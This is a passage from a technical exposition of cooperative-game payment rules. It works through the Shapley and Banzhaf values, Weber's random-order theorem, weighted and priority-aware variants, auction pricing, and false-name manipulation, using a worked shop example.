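A mistake about the baseline does change the total. If the owner believes the shop would have earned 90 without help, when the right figure is 100, the owner pays out 46 instead of 36. The extra 10 is split equally among the three helpers, because each of them comes first in a third of the orders. This matters in practice because the owner can count the 136 in the till but has to estimate what the shop would have earned without help.

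### Rules that pay too much or too little

The last-in rule pays 60 in the shop because every helper's contribution there grows as more people are present. Game theorists call a game with this property *convex*. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, notes that a player's marginal contribution in such a game is largest when the player joins everyone else. If the helpers join in the order A, B, C, each is credited with 12, while the last-in payments are 30, 18 and 12. A and B are paid more than their credits, and C is paid the same. Since the credits add up to the full 36, the last-in payments must add up to more. The excess can be much larger. If a job worth 100 needs all ten people, each one's last-in contribution is 100, and the rule pays out 1,000.

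The last-in rule pays out too little when contributions shrink as the group grows. If each of two helpers would add 10 alone and they add 15 together, the rule pays each helper only the 5 they add by joining second, leaving 5 undistributed. The payments equal the total value whenever each player adds the same amount to every group, and otherwise only by coincidence.

Scaling the last-in payments down to fit the total makes them add up, but it can give the other players part of the pay for one player's separate work. Multiplying 30, 18 and 12 by 36/60 gives 18, 10.80 and 7.20, which add up to 36. Now suppose that A also repairs the owner's garage, a separate job worth 10 that doesn't involve B or C. The value created rises to 46 and the last-in payments become 40, 18 and 12, which scale to about 26.29, 11.83 and 7.89. A gets only 8.29 more for a job worth 10, and B and C get the rest although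 they did nothing new. The Shapley rule raises A's payment from 20 to 30 and leaves B's at 11 and C's at 5. Scaling also fails when either of two helpers could do the whole job alone, because both last-in payments are then zero.

The *Banzhaf value*, the unweighted average of a player's marginal contributions, pays out only 34.5 of the shop's 36. To see why, we can collect terms as before, but with the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, for every set of other players. The value of a group $J$ then has the coefficient $(2|J|-n)/2^{n-1}$ in the total, which is −1/4 for one helper, 1/4 for two and 3/4 for all three. The values of the partial groups therefore don't drop out, and only three quarters of the full 36 is counted. The single helpers' values sum to 18 and the pairs' values to 48, so the total is $-18/4+48/4+27=34.5$.

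Payments based on the Banzhaf value can total more or less than the value created. If any two of three helpers can do a job worth 36, adding a given helper gets the job done for two of the four possible sets of others, so each is paid 18 and the total is 54. In the job that needs all ten people, adding a given person gets it done for only one of 512 sets, and the payments total about 1.95 instead of 100.

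A still simpler rule would pay each player the average value of the groups that include that player. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) applies this rule to a three-player game in which all the players together are worth 8. The payments are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to nearly twice the amount available.

#### How likely is each helper to come first?

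The weights in these rules are the probabilities that a player finds each set of others already there. Under the last-in rule, each helper is certain to come last, although only one can. Under the Banzhaf value, each of three helpers has a probability of 1/4 of coming first, so these probabilities sum to 3/4, although somebody always comes first. The Shapley weights give each helper a probability of 1/3 for every position, as in a randomly ordered queue.

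The random arrival times that shortened A's calculation also make this comparison exact. At time $t$, each helper is present with probability $t$, and the average added earnings are

$$f(t)=18t+12t^2+6t^3,$$

which is 0 when nobody comes and 36 when everybody does. Now pay each helper the average amount they would add to whichever of the others are present. The payments are $12+12t+6t^2$ to A, $6+6t+6t^2$ to B and $6t+6t^2$ to C, and together they make

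$$18+24t+18t^2=f'(t).$$

The total is the rate at which $f$ rises, because a small increase in everyone's probability of being present raises average earnings through each helper's contribution. Setting $t=0$ pays everyone what they would add alone, for a total of 18. Setting $t=1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value, with a total of 34.5, and $t=1$ gives the last-in rule, with a total of 60. The Shapley rule averages over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. Averaging a rate of change over that interval gives the total change, $f(1)-f(0)=36$, which is the continuous form of the telescoping sum.

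A payer could choose some other distribution for $t$. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) proved that every rule meeting four conditions comes from some distribution for $t$. The rule must be linear and independent of names, it must never give negative payments when extra players do no harm, and it must pay a player who always adds the same amount exactly that amount. Among these rules, only the one from the uniform distribution, the Shapley value, always makes the payments add up to the value created. If a job worth 1 needs $k$ particular people, the total payment at a given $t$ is $kt^{k-1}$, so the payments sum to 1 only if the average of $t^{k-1}$ is $1/k$. The distribution must be uniform because this has to hold for every $k$, and only the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has all these averages.

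Dubey and colleagues studied rules whose payments do not add up to the value created because they wanted to measure the prospects of someone about to take a particular role in a game. They regarded efficiency as a natural requirement only for fair division. If three people each judge their own prospects from private information, their estimates need not sum to what the group will earn. But a payer with 36 to hand out needs payments that sum to 36.

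### Weber's theorem

The Shapley rule is not the only one whose payments add up to the value created. Paying each player their marginal contribution in a fixed queue also does this. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) works out the range of such rules. For a given profile $a$, the value that the group $J$ adds is $u(J)=v(a_J)-v(\varnothing)$. Weber's result concerns payment rules with three properties.

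A rule is *linear* if the payments for two independent sources of earnings combined equal the sum of the payments for each, and if doubling all the values doubles all the payments. Scaled last-in payments are not linear, as the garage repair showed. A rule has the *null-player property* if it pays nothing to a player whose marginal contribution to every group is zero. A rule is *monotonic* if every payment is at least zero in any game where adding players never lowers the value.

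Among rules with these properties, the ones that always add up are exactly the averages over orders. For each such rule there is a probability distribution $p$ on the orders, the same for every game, such that

$$\Pi_i(a)=\sum_{\sigma}p(\sigma)\left[v\big(a_{P_i^\sigma\cup\{i\}}\big)-v\big(a_{P_i^\sigma}\big)\right].$$

Game theorists call rules that average marginal contributions over possible orders of the players *random-order values*. The Shapley rule gives every order the probability $1/n!$, and a fixed queue gives one order the probability 1. With unequal probabilities, the payments still add up to the value created, but the rule is generally no longer anonymous.

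One half of the theorem is easy, since the marginal contributions telescope to the total value in every order and so in any average of orders. *Values for Cooperative Games over Graphs and Games with Inadmissible Coalitions* (Hellman and Peretz, 2015) proves the other half using the conditions one at a time.

Linearity comes first. Any table of group values is a sum of simple tables in which one group has a value and all the others have zero, so each payment is a weighted sum of group values. Next, take a non-empty group $J$ without player $i$, and consider a game in which $J$ and $J\cup\{i\}$ are worth 1 and every other group is worth 0. Player $i$ never changes anything in this game, so the null-player property sets $i$'s payment to zero. The two groups' values must therefore enter $i$'s payment with equal and opposite weights, and the payment takes the form

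$$\Pi_i=\sum_{J\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q_i(J)\left[u(J\cup\{i\})-u(J)\right].$$

Monotonicity implies that no weight $q_i(J)$ is negative. Suppose a group is worth 1 if it contains all of $J$ and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. Player $i$ changes the value only by joining exactly $J$, so $i$'s payment in this game is $q_i(J)$. Adding players never lowers the value in this game, so by monotonicity the payment cannot be negative.

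Efficiency then ties the different players' weights together. A diagram can show this, with a point for every group, from the empty shop to the full one, and an arrow from each group to every group formed by adding one member. The arrow from $J$ to $J\cup\{i\}$ carries the weight $q_i(J)$. Collecting the terms for $u(J)$, as in the second proof above, shows that the total weight on the arrows into $J$ must equal the total weight on the arrows out of it. The exceptions are the empty group, whose outgoing arrows have a total weight of 1, and the full group, whose incoming arrows also have a total weight of 1. Under the Shapley rule, for example, two arrows of 1/6 lead into the shop's group of A and B, and one arrow of 1/3 leads out. Algaba, Rémila and Solal (2024), in *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration*, call any rule with such weights a flow method,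 because the weights behave like water moving through pipes without leaks.

The last step is to split the flow into routes from the empty group to the full group. Each route adds one player at a time, so it corresponds to an order of the players. We choose any route whose arrows all have positive weight, give its order a probability equal to the smallest weight along the route, and subtract that amount from each of its arrows. The remaining flow still balances at every group, and at least one more arrow now has zero weight. Repeating this a finite number of times uses up the entire flow, and the probabilities sum to 1. In the shop, the route through {A} and then {A, B} has weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the order A, B, C gets probability 1/6. Five more rounds give the same probability to each of the other orders.

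With more players, different distributions over orders can produce identical payments, because the payments depend only on the weights of the arrows. For example, four players can line up in 24 orders. Averaging over only the 12 that can be reached from A, B, C, D by an even number of swaps gives the exact Shapley payments in every game, because each arrow in the diagram has the same weight as it does when averaging over all 24.

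#### Why each condition is necessary

A rule that lacks just one of Weber's three properties can still make payments that add up to the value created, without being an average over orders. The equal split is linear and monotonic, but it pays players who contribute nothing. Last-in payments scaled to match the total, where such scaling is possible, are not linear.

Without monotonicity, some orders can have negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. Suppose the owner adds the credits from the orders B, A, C and B, C, A and subtracts those from A, C, B. Then A gets 36, B gets −6 and C gets 6. These payments sum to 36, but B owes the owner 6 even though B's help never lowers the shop's earnings.

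Linearity may seem the least compelling of the three conditions, since a payer might not care whether payments for separate jobs add up. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) shows that, with at least three players, a payer can instead require each player's payment to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Scaled last-in payments fail this requirement too, because B's payment changed when A repaired the garage. Khmelnitskaya combined the requirement with efficiency, the null-player property and a slightly different version of monotonicity, under which a player's payment never falls when only the groups containing that player become more valuable. The rules that meet all these conditions are again exactly the averages over orders, so they are also linear.

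The replacement does not work with two players. Suppose A always receives the smaller of A's two possible contributions and B the larger of B's. If only A and B work in the shop, A gets the smaller of 12 and 18, and B gets the larger of 6 and 12. Both receive 12, and the payments sum to the 24 they created. The payments always sum to the value created, because the rule pays as if A came first when the two create more together than separately, and as if B came first when they create less. The order depends on the game, so no fixed distribution on orders describes the rule.

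Some groups may also be impossible. If C cannot start work until A has unlocked the stockroom, the shop has no earnings figure for C alone or for B and C. Hellman and Peretz proved that the theorem still holds when we use only the orders that pass through possible groups. The credits still telescope along each of these orders. A rule that meets all of Weber's conditions exists if and only if there is at least one such order, and this shop has three: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C.

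## What does anonymity require, and when is it given up?

Many payment rules are efficient, and anonymity narrows the choice. A payment rule is *anonymous* if, whenever two players swap roles, their payments swap too and everyone else's payment stays the same. Suppose A and C trade jobs in the shop, so that C now adds 12 alone and A adds nothing alone. Under the Shapley rule, C now gets 20, A gets 5, and B still gets 11. The fixed queue A, B, C is not anonymous, because it paid each of them 12 before the trade but would now pay A nothing, B 6 and C 30.

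The Shapley rule is anonymous because it gives every order the same probability. Suppose players $i$ and $j$ exchange roles, and we also exchange their places in each order. Then $j$ joins the new order in the same circumstances in which $i$ joined the old one, and earns the same credit. When A and C exchange roles, for example, A's credit of 30 in the order B, C, A becomes C's credit in the order B, A, C. Each old order matches exactly one new order, and both have probability $1/n!$, so $j$'s average after the exchange equals $i$'s average before it. The other players' averages stay the same for the same reason. If the matched orders had different probabilities, the averages could differ.

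*Equal treatment*, a weaker condition, requires equal pay for two players who would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Anonymity implies equal treatment. When two such players swap roles, no group's value changes, so their payments must stay the same. Anonymity also requires their payments to swap, so the two payments must be equal. Equal treatment does not imply anonymity. An owner could use the Shapley rule whenever two helpers contribute equally and the queue A, B, C otherwise. Equal contributors would always get equal pay, but in the shop, where all three contribute differently, pay would depend on names.

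Neither condition makes payments similar. Suppose a job worth 100 needs the one person who has a key and any one of nine assistants. The keyholder adds the full 100 except in the one-tenth of orders where they come first, so they are paid 90. The nine assistants split the remaining 10, about 1.11 each. Anonymity guarantees only that an assistant who held the key instead would get the 90.

Feldman and colleagues use the word "anonymity" for a narrower condition. If only one strategy profile has a value different from the baseline, the payer must split the difference equally among the players who did not play null in it. They want this condition because the data companies in their advertising market come and go, so the rule has to work for whoever turns up. Unequal terms, they argue, would require private contracts with at least some of the companies. They add that market regulations typically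 forbid discrimination among clients. However, a payer can publish unequal terms for whole categories of players without negotiating with anyone. Setting different terms for each player is harder to justify when the players keep changing and the payer doesn't know them.

### Weighted Shapley values

A payer can drop anonymity and keep efficiency by making some orders more likely than others. Suppose only A and B work in the shop. A adds 12 alone, B adds 6 alone, and together they add 24. If A comes first with probability $p$, A's average credit is $12p + 18(1-p) = 18 - 6p$, and B's is $12p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 6p$. These sum to 24 for every $p$. With $p = 1/2$, A gets 15 and B gets 9. With $p = 1/4$, A gets 16.50 and B gets 7.50.

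Dividing joint gains unequally gives the same payments. A and B together produce 6 more than they produce separately. This is the *dividend* of their group, the part of its value that none of its smaller groups produces. The Shapley rule splits every dividend equally among the group's members. A *weighted Shapley value* gives each player a fixed positive weight and splits every dividend in proportion to the weights. If A's weight is 3 and B's is 1, A gets 4.50 of the 6 and B gets 1.50, so their total payments are again 16.50 and 7.50.

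With all three helpers, the dividends are 12 for A alone, 6 for B alone, 6 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and 6 for the three together. The other dividends are zero. Splitting each dividend equally gives A $12+3+3+2=20$. If C has weight 2 and A and B each have weight 1, A gets 18.50, B gets 10.50 and C gets 7. The payments sum to 36 because each dividend is fully divided. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) uses this method to share tolls among road segments. In one of its three-player examples, the ordinary payments of 30, 45 and 15 become 20, 60 and 10 when the middle player's weight doubles.

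The payer fills each queue from the back, drawing the last player with probability proportional to weight, then the next-to-last from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. With weights 1, 1 and 2, C comes last in half of the draws instead of a third. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) proves that averaging credits over these queues always gives the weighted Shapley value. It also covers a more general version, developed by Kalai and Samet in 1987, that sorts players into ranks. Players of one rank always arrive before players of the next, and weights affect only the order within a rank. If every player has a separate rank, the queue is fixed.

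A larger weight gives a player a larger share of what a group gains by working together, but also a larger share of what it loses through overlap, so it can reduce the player's payment. Suppose two helpers would add 10 each alone but only 15 together, which makes their joint dividend −5. With weights of 3 and 1, the helper with the larger weight bears 3.75 of the shortfall and gets 6.25, while the other bears 1.25 and gets 8.75.

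*Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (2026) derives the players' weights from an evaluator's judgments about positions in joint projects. For a two-person project, the evaluator in effect states what chance of winning the whole gain would be as attractive as holding a given position. If that chance is 3/4 for A's position in a project with B, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. One such judgment for each pair is enough to find all the weights, if the judgments are consistent. For example, if A's weight is three times B's and B's is twice C's, then A's must be six times C's. Judgments about projects with three or more people can then be used to check the weights, which predict what those judgments should be.

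### Priority for originals over copies

Equal treatment has an awkward result when one player copies another. Suppose A writes a product description that adds 12 to the shop's earnings, and C hands in a copy. Either version alone would add 12 and the two together add no more, so the Shapley rule pays A and C 6 each. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in machine learning, where some training data derive from other data. Its method lets the payer require certain players to come before others. If A must precede C, A gets 12 and C gets nothing.

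Their rule combines two kinds of priority. "Hard" priority rules out every order in which a derived contribution precedes its source. "Soft" priority gives each player a weight that reflects, for example, trust or legal risk, and a larger weight pushes the player towards the back of the orders that remain. The payer again fills the queue from the back. A player is eligible for a place if no unplaced player has to come after them. Let $M_t$ be the set of players eligible for place $t$, and let $w_i$ be player $i$'s weight. The probability of an allowed order $\sigma$ is proportional to

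$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{w_{\sigma_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}w_k},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the player in place $t$.

The factor $|M_t|$, the number of eligible players, corrects a bias in how the orders are drawn. Suppose that in the shop A must come before C, and all weights are equal. The allowed orders are ABC, ACB and BAC, so either B or C comes last. If the payer picked between B and C at random, ACB, the only order with B last, would have a probability of 1/2, and the other two would have 1/4 each. With the correction, each order has a probability of 1/3, and the payments are 14 for A, 12 for B and 10 for C. C gets twice the 5 that the ordinary rule gives, because C's work is worth more once A is there. Putting the original first therefore cuts the pay of a copier but raises the pay of someone who builds on the original.

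Lee and colleagues tested the rule on images from eight simulated data providers, each with 100 images. The value of a set of images was the accuracy of a simple classifier that used them. One provider owned the originals, another supplied rotated or blurred versions, and four supplied images generated by AI models trained on those two sets. A copier duplicated images from the first two providers, and a "poisoner" did the same but randomly changed the labels. In the test on handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. Restricting the orders gave the copier a negative value, and larger weights on the copier and poisoner reduced their credit further. The researchers chose those weights because they already believed these data were less useful, so the experiment shows that the weights have the intended effect but not how a payer should choose them.

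The values also depend on which players must precede which others. In a second test, the players were 12 facts about a person, such as age and occupation, that a model used to predict whether the person earned more than \$50,000. Replacing a crude list of priorities with a more detailed one changed the values noticeably. Adding or deleting a single priority usually shifted the values by less than 5% overall, though a few priorities had a much larger effect.

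Priorities can conflict. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no order respects all three preferences. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allow every order but make it less likely the more strongly it violates the stated priorities. They applied this to 20 older language models. A group's value was the score of an answer that combined its members' answers, and the priorities came from people's votes between pairs of models. Without priorities, GPT-4 had the highest value, 1.26. When the votes had a strong influence, its value rose to 6.85, more than five times that of the runner-up, because it usually came first and did well alone. When the researchers also strongly favoured open-source models, GPT-4 fell to fourth place with 1.05, and an open-source model led with 3.98. They conclude that priority-aware valuation cannot be fully automatic,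 because the data alone cannot determine how much each kind of priority should count.

### Losing bidders before winners

In an auction, a payer can favour some players over others based on what they did. In *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges*, Lindsay (2017) describes a seller who values an item at 10, a buyer L who values it at 22, and a buyer H who values it at 26. Selling to H creates a gain of 16. The Shapley value gives 10 of this to the seller, 4 to H and 2 to L, although L buys nothing. If L were left out of the calculation, the seller and H would split the 16 equally at a price of 18, which is less than L would pay.

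Lindsay's solution averages only over the orders in which losing bidders come before winners. L then arrives first and adds nothing. If the seller comes next, the seller adds 12, the gain from selling to L, and H adds the other 4. If H comes next, H adds nothing and the seller adds 16. On average the seller gets 14, H gets 2 and L gets 0, and the price is 24. L receives no money but still affects the price, because the seller could sell to L instead.

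The payments sum to the full gain, as they do for any average over orders. The orders depend on the bids, not on who made them, so L and H would swap payments if they swapped valuations. However, the rule can break equal treatment when bids tie. Suppose a seller offers two units that it values at zero, one buyer bids 20 for a unit, and two others each bid 10. An arbitrary choice decides which of the tied bidders gets the second unit. Under Lindsay's rule, the winner of that unit gains about 1.67 and the loser gains nothing.

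The rule also gives buyers a reason to understate how much they are willing to pay. If H bids 23 instead of 26 in the first example, H still wins but pays 22.50 instead of 24. Lindsay acknowledges that sincere bidding is not always the best strategy.

### One player under several names

Players can abuse an anonymous rule if they can choose how many names to use. Suppose a job worth 12 needs both A and B, so the Shapley rule pays them 6 each. B then registers as two people, each doing part of B's work, and the job needs all three parts. Each name gets 4, so B collects 8. With $k$ names B would collect $12k/(k+1)$, which is 9 for three names and 10 for five. A weighted Shapley value would pay B the same amount if B had weight $k$ and A had weight 1, so B in effect chooses a weight by inventing names. Feldman and colleagues want anonymity in markets whose members come and go, where the payer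 may find this very hard to detect.

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005), Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that no payment rule, Shapley or otherwise, can treat equal contributors equally, pay out the full value and make false names unprofitable. Equal treatment and full payment force a split of 6 and 6 in the first version of the job and 4, 4 and 4 in the second, so B gains by splitting into two names under any such rule.

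Giving up full payment can remove the incentive to use extra names. The Banzhaf value pays each of the three names a quarter of 12, so B's two names collect 6, the same as with one name, and three names would collect only 4.50. But when B uses two names, the payments total 9, leaving 3 unpaid. If the payer scales the payments up to total 12, each name gets 4 and B again collects 8.

Splitting can lower a player's total payment. Suppose two voters have 5 votes each, and a proposal worth 12 needs 6 votes, so each voter gets 6. If one of them splits into five people with one vote each, any of the five can supply the sixth vote. The other voter then gets credit for the 12 except when that voter comes first, so the five names together get only 2. Splitting helps when the new names are all necessary and hurts when they can replace one another. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*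 (2014) describes a voter who gains a third by splitting in two but loses by splitting in five. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that large voters who split cannot raise their combined Shapley payment above twice their share of the votes. Yokoo and colleagues prove that determining whether a split would raise a player's payment is NP-complete in general, which may deter some players, but the answer is obvious in simple cases like B's.

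When players can replace one another, they gain by pretending to be one person. If a job worth 12 needs A and either B or C, the Shapley rule pays A 8 and the others 2 each. If B and C pose as one person, they together collect 6 instead of 4.

#### What resistance costs

A payer can make both tricks pointless by treating each skill as a player and paying people the sum for their skills, whatever names they use. The payer must know which skills matter and what each combination would earn. In the job that needs A and two of B's skills, B then gets 8 under one name or two, so splitting no longer helps. But A gets only 4 even when B is honest, so two equally necessary people receive unequal pay.

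Paying for skills also gives people a reason to hide them. Suppose one person has both skills B and C in the job that needs A and either B or C. That person gets 4 by declaring both skills and 6 by declaring only one. Yokoo and colleagues propose payments for skills that leave no group better off working separately and make hiding a skill unprofitable. In this job, all 12 would go to A. For some jobs, no such payments exist.

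*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) looks for a rule that always exists, and proves that it must sometimes pay for a useless skill. Consider a job worth 12 that needs either skills $a$ and $b$ or skills $c$ and $d$. If the rule paid nothing for useless skills, then $a$ and $b$ would share the full 12 when only $a$, $b$ and $d$ were present. Someone who had $a$, $b$ and $c$ could therefore collect 12 by hiding $c$, so the rule must pay at least 12 for those three skills when all four are present. The same argument applies to each of the four sets of three skills, so their payments sum to at least 48. That sum counts each skill three times, so the four skills together must receive at least 16, which is more than the job is worth.

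Ohta and colleagues' rule first calculates Shapley payments for the full list of skills anyone might have. It then divides whatever the declared skills earn in those fixed proportions. Declaring another skill can only raise the total and the declarer's share of it, so no one gains by hiding a skill. In the example the four skills have equal proportions, so if only $a$, $b$ and $d$ are present, each gets 4, including the useless $d$. Ohta and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind must also weaken Shapley's conditions on equal treatment and on adding up payments from separate games.

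Another approach is to group the names that belong together. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies markets for training data, where a provider can open several accounts and submit the same examples through each. Its rule groups similar submissions into clusters, replaces each cluster with a standard version, and calculates payments for the clusters instead of the accounts. In a simulation with eight providers, using false names and duplicates together multiplied a cheater's payment by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley rule. With clustering the factor was 0.96, so cheating slightly reduced the payment.

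Clustering cannot detect a provider who splits a dataset among three accounts without overlap, because no two accounts hold similar examples. In the same simulation, splitting the data this way multiplied the provider's payment by 1.60 under the ordinary rule and by 1.61 with clustering. Only a rule given the true owner of every account reduced the factor to 1. Priorities between originals and copies have a similar problem, because the priority-aware rule does not check whether the stated origins are true.

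Looser standards for similarity catch more copies but also merge the data of honest providers. With a loose standard, the clean split into three accounts multiplied the payment by 1.84, which is worse than having no defence. In another test, Burnat and Davidson wrongly linked data at a rate of 40% and divided each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. A cheater then multiplied the payment by 2.46, because every extra account claimed another share of the payment for clusters that also contained other people's data. Dividing the payment according to the number of distinct examples from each account cut the effect of such errors by more than half.

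A fee for each name would also discourage splitting. In the job worth 12, a second name brings B 2 more, a third brings 1 more and a fourth 0.60. With a fee of 1.50 for each extra name, B would stop at two names, and a fee above 2 would remove the gain from splitting. But the payer has to set the fee without knowing how much a false name is worth, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too if it applied to every account.

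## Is this the only rule with these properties?

Efficiency and anonymity do not single out the Shapley rule, because an equal split has both. In 1953 Shapley proved that the average over all orders is the only efficient and anonymous rule that also has the null-player property and is additive. Under the null-player property, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Under *additivity*, the first half of linearity, each player's payment for two separate jobs together equals the sum of the payments for each job alone.

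Shapley originally used three conditions instead of four. He combined efficiency and the null-player property into one condition, which requires that if some set of players accounts for all the value in a game, those players share all of it. Unlike Weber's theorem on averages over orders, Shapley's does not need monotonicity, because anonymity already rules out negative weights.

### The proof with dividends

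The Shapley rule meets the two new conditions. A player who never adds anything gets zero, the average of zeros. When two jobs are combined, a player's credit in each order is the sum of their credits for the separate jobs, so the averages add up too. It is harder to prove that no other rule meets all four conditions.

Let $u(J)=v(a_J)-v(\varnothing)$ again be the value that a group $J$ adds. As a formula, the dividend of $J$ is

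$$d(J)=u(J)-\sum_{K\subsetneq J}d(K).$$

In the shop, the dividend of the full group is $36-(12+6+0+6+6+0)=6$.

We can treat each dividend as a separate job. The job for $J$ earns $d(J)$ if all the members of $J$ are present, whoever else is there, and nothing otherwise. Any group $K$ then earns the dividends of all the groups inside it, which add up to $u(K)$, so the jobs together reproduce the whole table of earnings.

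Take any rule that meets the four conditions and apply it to one of these jobs. Players outside $J$ never change the earnings, so they get nothing. The members of $J$ are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. By efficiency these amounts sum to $d(J)$, so each member gets $d(J)/|J|$. Additivity then gives the payment for all the jobs together:

$$\Pi_i(a)=\sum_{J\ni i}\frac{d(J)}{|J|}.$$

The conditions have fixed every payment, so at most one rule can meet them, and the Shapley rule does.

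| Group | Dividend | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 20 | 11 | 5 |

The proof uses anonymity only to give equal pay to interchangeable players, so the weaker condition of equal treatment is sufficient.

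Splitting dividends gives the same result as averaging over orders because, as lecture slides from Leipzig University show, a player's marginal contribution to a group is a sum of dividends, one for each set made up of the player and some, all or none of the group's members. When A joins B and C, these dividends are 12, 6, 6 and 6, which add up to 30. So in any queue, each set's dividend goes to whichever member arrives last. Every member is equally likely to be last, so on average they share it equally.

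### The version for players with strategies

Feldman and colleagues state a uniqueness theorem for players who choose among several strategies, which is Theorem 4.10 in their paper. They fix the strategies each player has and count every possible value function as a game. They then require three things of a payment rule:

- Normalization: a player who plays null gets nothing.
- Anonymity, in their narrow sense: if a single profile $a^*$ has a value different from $v(\varnothing)$, its active players (those not playing null) share the difference equally, and nobody gets anything at any other profile.
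- Additivity: for a given profile, the payments for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the payments for each.

The three conditions determine a single rule, the equal split among active players. The conclusion that the Shapley rule is the only one that meets them is therefore false as written.

This is because any value function $v$ is a sum of simpler ones. One piece gives every profile the value $v(\varnothing)$. For each profile $b$ other than $\varnothing$, another piece gives $b$ the value $v(b)-v(\varnothing)$ and every other profile zero. If the players choose the profile $a$, then by the anonymity condition payments are zero in every piece except the one for $a$, where the active players share $v(a)-v(\varnothing)$ equally. By additivity, that is also their payment in the original game. In the shop each helper would get 12, and C would get an equal share even when C adds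 nothing. Normalization doesn't prevent this, because it covers only players who play null.

A two-player game shows the conflict with the Shapley rule. Suppose the value is 1 when player 1 plays $x$ and player 2 plays null, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 could be a street musician who drives away player 1's only customer. If player 1 plays $x$ and player 2 plays an active strategy $y$, the total is 0. When player 1 comes first, player 1's credit is 1 and player 2's is −1. When player 2 comes first, both credits are 0. The Shapley rule therefore pays 1/2 to player 1 and −1/2 to player 2, whereas the anonymity condition requires paying both players 0.

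The simple games in Shapley's proof keep their value when extra players join, so outsiders deserve nothing. When only one profile has value, an extra active player reduces that value to zero, and an equal split doesn't account for who caused the loss. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) starts from games in which a single group has value, but it uses Shapley's four conditions, and the outsiders get negative payments.

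The argument starts from the full group and works down. If the full group of three is worth 1 and every other group is worth 0, each member gets 1/3. In a second game, only the group of A and B is worth 1. If we add the two games, C never changes any group's value and must get nothing, so C must get −1/3 in the second game to cancel the 1/3 from the first. The full group earns nothing in the second game, so the payments must sum to zero, and A and B get 1/6 each. The value of A and B's group has these same weights in the Shapley payments.

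Feldman and colleagues' 2016 conference paper leaves the theorem to the full version. Their 2020 journal version has the same three conditions as the 2018 text. Neither gives a proof, but both say that the narrow anonymity condition can replace efficiency and fairness in Shapley's argument.

#### A repair

The theorem becomes true if the anonymity condition applies to games like those in Shapley's proof. Each of these games has a non-empty set $J$ of players and an active strategy $b_j$ for each player $j$ in $J$. The value is $v(\varnothing)+w$ when every member of $J$ plays their chosen strategy, whatever the others do, and $v(\varnothing)$ otherwise. Under the repaired condition, each member of $J$ gets $w/|J|$ when they all play these strategies, and the other players get nothing. If any member of $J$ plays something else, nobody gets anything.

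Together with additivity, this condition leaves only the Shapley rule. For every set $J$ and every choice $b$ of active strategies for its members, define the dividend $d(b)$ as before, using the profiles in which some members of $J$ play their part of $b$ and everyone else plays null. The value of any profile is then

$$v(a)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{J}d(a_J),$$

where $J$ runs over the non-empty sets of players who are active in $a$. So $v$ is a constant plus a sum of games of the kind that the repaired condition covers, one for each choice $b$. At the profile $a$, only the games whose chosen strategies match $a$ pay anything. Player $i$ therefore gets the sum of $d(a_J)/|J|$ over the sets $J$ that include $i$, which is the Shapley payment.

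The Shapley rule also meets the repaired condition. If the members of $J$ all play their chosen strategies, the value appears when the last of them arrives, and each is equally likely to be last. If any of them plays something else, no restricted profile contains the full set of chosen strategies, so every player's credit is zero.

The musician example now comes out correctly. Its value function is the sum of a game worth 1 whenever player 1 plays $x$ and a game worth −1 whenever player 1 plays $x$ and player 2 plays $y$. Player 1 gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and player 2 gets −1/2. Normalization follows from the other two conditions, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it.

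Feldman and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no other reasonable rule could avoid the revenue losses they find under the Shapley rule. With the repair, the argument covers every rule that meets the two conditions. But the legal ban on discrimination that they cite supports only the part of the repaired condition that requires equal shares within $J$. It doesn't justify paying out the full amount or making the payments additive.

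#### Strategies that nobody played

A payer could also apply Shapley's four conditions directly to games with strategies. Whether the Shapley rule is then the only one that satisfies them depends on the definition of a null player. If a player is null at a profile $a$ when they add nothing to any restricted profile of $a$, the proof with dividends works at every profile, and only the Shapley rule satisfies the conditions. If a player is null only when none of their strategies ever affects the value, other rules satisfy them too.

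For example, suppose A and B work in the shop without C, with A at the till. Together they add 24, while alone A would add 12 and B would add 6. If A had redone the window instead, A alone would have added 10 and the two together 20. When A comes first, a payer could use a history in which A starts at the window and earns 10, B joins and earns 10, and A then moves to the till and earns the last 4. When B comes first, B earns 6 and A earns 18, as usual. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 16 and B gets 8, whereas the Shapley rule pays them 15 and 9.

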